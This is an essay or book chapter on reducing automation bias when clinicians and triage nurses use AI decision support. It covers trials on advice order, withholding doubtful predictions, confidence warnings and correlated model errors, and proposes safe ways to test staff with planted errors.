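Anchoring on the software's advice can help if the software is better than the reviewer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis first, while others wrote their own answers and then revised them.

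Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and then revised, and 85% when the AI went first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. It also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the other group, though that difference could be chance too.

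The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so the trial tested how well physicians use good advice more than whether they catch bad advice. Even so, among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it lowered scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52.

The physician's answers could also anchor the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the model was instructed to disregard these answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software produce its recommendation before it receives the nurse's. A risk model that uses only vital signs and the main complaint cannot copy the triage level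 the nurse chose, but a language model that reads her notes might pick up her opinion from them.

Judging the patient before seeing the software's recommendation adds little work for a triage nurse, who has to choose a level anyway. It does not help catch errors that the nurse and the software both make, which were common in the trauma experiment.

### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

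Selective prediction deals with the same problem by hiding doubtful advice so that it cannot mislead anyone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each cause.

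Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the prediction was doubtful.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments given | Necessary treatments not given |
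|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The doubtful prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| The message that the model had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Accuracy recovered five of the 12 points it had lost. The remaining gap in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is less likely to be. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the model deferred to them.

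Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen made the other causes easier to forget. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first.

Developers often test selective prediction in simulations, which assume that people who receive no advice decide as they would if the software did not exist. Under that assumption, the gain here would have been 12 points, but it was five. The test also favored the method, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect filter. Hospital software has to estimate which of its recommendations are wrong without knowing the correct diagnoses.

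This makes it possible for withholding to do more harm than good. Write *w* for the share of withheld recommendations that are wrong, and *v* for the share of those patients whom nurses would rate wrongly without advice. With a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, and assuming again that nurses who reject a wrong level choose the right one, withholding reduces errors only if

*v* < *w* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

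Suppose half of the withheld recommendations are wrong, and nurses have a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10%. Withholding then helps only if nurses would be wrong about fewer than 25% of these patients on their own. That is hard to achieve because the software will tend to be unsure about difficult cases. Nurses would also still see the wrong recommendations that the software makes with confidence.

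Undertreatment in this experiment corresponds to under-triage, which is usually more dangerous than over-triage. But a triage tool normally recommends a single level, so withholding that recommendation leaves no other predictions to distract the nurse. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which hiding the AI's whole answer reduced the harm from wrong advice.

Experience with decision support may also help. When the model deferred, clinicians who had never used decision support missed a larger share of the necessary treatments than they did without AI, by 13 percentage points. The increase was two points for clinicians who had used it. The experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so familiarity with the software may not explain the difference.

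### Warnings from other models

Software can also attach a warning to doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial so far published only as a preprint. They gave 72 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. All the doctors had been trained to use language models.

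Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard medical benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models. According to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

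Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same doctors saw both.

The result may also depend on the fact that the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The protocol by Qazi and colleagues lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. It had no particular tendency to make the inserted errors and could recognize them as wrong, but it might well have rated a mistake of its own highly.

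### When the other models make the same mistake

Comparing models' diagnoses can identify difficult cases. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were right 91.3% of the time in one dataset and 77.6% in another. A doctor could reasonably look more closely at the cases where the models disagreed. In the second dataset, though, more than one in five of the diagnoses they agreed on were wrong.

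Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so replacing the raters with more accurate ones might not make them more independent.

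Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much this reduces the value of a second opinion. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* judges with an average correlation *r* is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

At the same correlation, three raters are worth about 2.1 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges.

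Even unanimous answers can be unreliable. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight of a system's candidate answers agreed. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of these answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79.0% were wrong on a much harder set of expert questions.

A traffic light that turns green in such cases can make a nurse less likely to catch the error. Suppose she catches 60% of wrong recommendations without a light, 90% when the light is red and 30% when it is green. If the software is wrong for 200 patients, she misses 80 errors without the light. If the raters approve 60 of the wrong recommendations and flag the other 140, she misses 42 of the approved ones and 14 of the flagged ones, or 56 in total. If they approve 120, she misses 84 approved and 8 flagged, or 92 in total. With these rates, the light reduces missed errors only if the raters approve fewer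 than half of the wrong recommendations.

The rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by recording how often staff catch errors under each color. Qazi and colleagues tried to limit the danger by making green hard to obtain and keeping a warning beside it. Hospitals should also choose the colors carefully, because red marked high confidence on the Swedish ambulance screens, low confidence in this trial, and the most urgent patients in many emergency departments. The words "check this recommendation" would be clearer than a color.

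Telling the models to argue with one another may not help. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When given documents containing evidence against their answers, the models changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original may be wrong, but the models kept at least 73% of their wrong answers.

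Models that all receive the same record would also all miss Mrs Hale's mottled skin.

### Why explanations and training are not enough

A good explanation might let a nurse find the mistake herself, but the intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study looked at the explanations hardly any more when the advice was unsafe. The format of an explanation does matter. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

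An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions and found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, although the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. Models that repeated their answers more consistently tended to score lower on the study's measure of how faithful their explanations were.

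Training has a similar limit. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors did worse when given wrong advice, despite 20 hours of instruction. Hospitals still need to teach staff how the software fails, but they also need to test whether staff can recognize a failure.

### Planting known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. A hospital could use a similar method to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, without having to work out the correct decisions afterwards.

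Suppose 25 nurses each review 20 invented patients, whose correct triage levels two experienced nurses have agreed on beforehand. The software's recommendation is wrong for four of the 20. If the 25 nurses together reject 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 40 of the 400 sound ones, their catch rate is 60% and their false override rate is 10%. Allowing for chance alone, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

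One nurse's result means very little. A nurse who catches two of four errors could have a true catch rate of 10% or 90%, so a manager who used the test to rank or discipline nurses would mostly be judging them on luck. The group's results are more useful if the hospital separates small errors from dangerous ones, such as assigning level 3 to a patient who needs level 1.

For a triage team, each joint decision should count as one result. The Washington teams took a median of 102 seconds per case. At that pace, a team could review about 50 invented patients in a 90-minute session. If a fifth of those patients came with a wrong recommendation, ten sessions would provide about 100 errors.

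A test that contains many errors may overestimate the share staff catch in ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers showed specialists mammograms with known cancers, both in a laboratory and mixed into their normal work as apparently real cases. The specialists found cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases had one, but missed the same cancers in normal work, where only 1% did. Triage nurses may likewise catch a smaller share of errors when the software is rarely wrong.

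Spreading a few planted errors over several months of work would be more realistic. Planting many errors might also keep staff alert, but it can make them reject too many sound recommendations. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* inserted fake tumors into a simulated screening task, and participants found more of the real targets. But their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, because they had become more willing to report a tumor without getting better at telling one from healthy tissue. If nurses reacted the same way to software that was right for 900 of 1,000 patients, they would reject about 120 more sound recommendations.

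### Testing staff without endangering patients

A hospital should never test a nurse by lowering a real patient's recommended urgency, because the patient could die if the nurse misses the error. Fake guns in X-ray images are a safe way to test security screeners because missing one harms nobody.

The software could reveal the test as soon as the nurse confirmed the false level, before that level took effect. But having seen it could still influence her next decision, as the wrong ratings did in the experiments on guilt. If the program crashed before revealing the test, the false level might remain in place. Falsely raising a patient's urgency is safer for that patient than falsely lowering it, but could delay care for someone else. Nurses who knew that some advice was false might dismiss a real warning as another test.

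Invented patients avoid most of these dangers. Actors could call a telephone triage line, with a supervisor ready to end the test before an ambulance left. A triage team could review invented files alongside real ones, as long as a coordinator who knew which were invented removed those before anyone allocated a ventilator. Nurses at a triage desk could review recorded cases on a tablet during a quiet hour. Videos would be better than written notes because they could show a patient's skin, breathing and confusion.

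A test call from an actor takes time and occupies a line that a real patient may need, so the supervisor should be able to stop all testing when the queue grows. Staff should know in advance that tests take place and what managers may do with the results.

### Audit and rehearsal

Planted cases can test only for errors that somebody has thought of. If nobody on the hospital staff suspects that the software underestimates urgency in patients who take beta blockers, nobody will plant that error. An independent auditor can find it by comparing a sample of real recommendations across groups of patients.

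The auditor should not report to the software company or to a manager whose main target is shorter waiting times. She also needs the authority to act on what she finds, for example by switching off recommendations for patients on beta blockers until the developer fixes the problem. The hospital should repeat both the audit and the planted cases after each significant software update, because a new version may make errors that staff have not learned to recognize.

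Staff can rehearse what to do after they notice an error. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then practiced diagnosis with a chatbot. A hospital exercise could also require the nurse to call the senior doctor about a doubtful case, which would show whether anybody answered within five minutes.

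A triage team could practice sharing information. The organizer might give one member a fact missing from everyone else's file, for example that the patient has moved his bed downstairs, and record whether the member mentioned it and whether the team changed the patient's priority. The hospital could also run some sessions with the software switched off, so that staff could still triage patients if it failed.

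### At the triage desk

A nurse with two minutes per patient can enter a triage level before she sees the software's recommendation, but she can't read three models' opinions or study an explanation. If her level and the software's differ, the patient should wait at the more urgent one, as on Mrs Hale's escalation card. A colleague needs to review the case only if the software's level is more urgent and the nurse still wants to lower it.

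This protects against under-triage unless the nurse and the software both underestimate the urgency. It also increases over-triage, so a crowded department might have to limit second looks to cases where the two ratings differ by two levels, or to particular complaints.

If the software withholds a recommendation, the screen should prompt nurses for something specific, such as a second set of vital signs. This might prevent them from taking the missing recommendation as reassurance, although the hospital would have to test the wording.

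### In a triage team

A team that works from files has time for each member to write down a priority before anyone speaks and before the software's score appears. This takes a few seconds and keeps the first speaker or the software from swaying every vote at once. The members then compare their priorities with one another and with the score.

If the assessments differ, someone should call the staff at the bedside and ask whether anything about the patient is missing from the file. The call brings in new information, whereas a second model would only process the same file again. If the team has several minutes per case, it could also use software that searches for evidence against the recommendation. The hospital could include invented patients in the team's regular training and compare the share of errors the team catches from one session to the next.

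### For a medic without communications

A medic who disagrees with the tablet's triage recommendation but cannot reach a doctor has nobody to settle the question. A second model on the same tablet would be a poor substitute for the doctor because it would use the same readings. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same basic design share more errors.

The medic can still choose a category first. If the tablet recommends a different one, it could set a timer for her to re-examine the casualty sooner than in an undisputed case. The medic and the tablet both categorised Private Lund as "delayed", so the timer would have helped only if it also ran when they agreed. The tablet should also set the shorter timer when it withholds a recommendation, so that the medic doesn't leave someone waiting because the screen is blank.

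Most other help for the medic has to come before deployment. Instructors can give her wrong recommendations for simulated casualties, interrupt her and turn the tablet off. After a mission, medical staff can compare the triage categories she first assigned and the tablet's recommendations with the surgeons' findings, and tell her the results.
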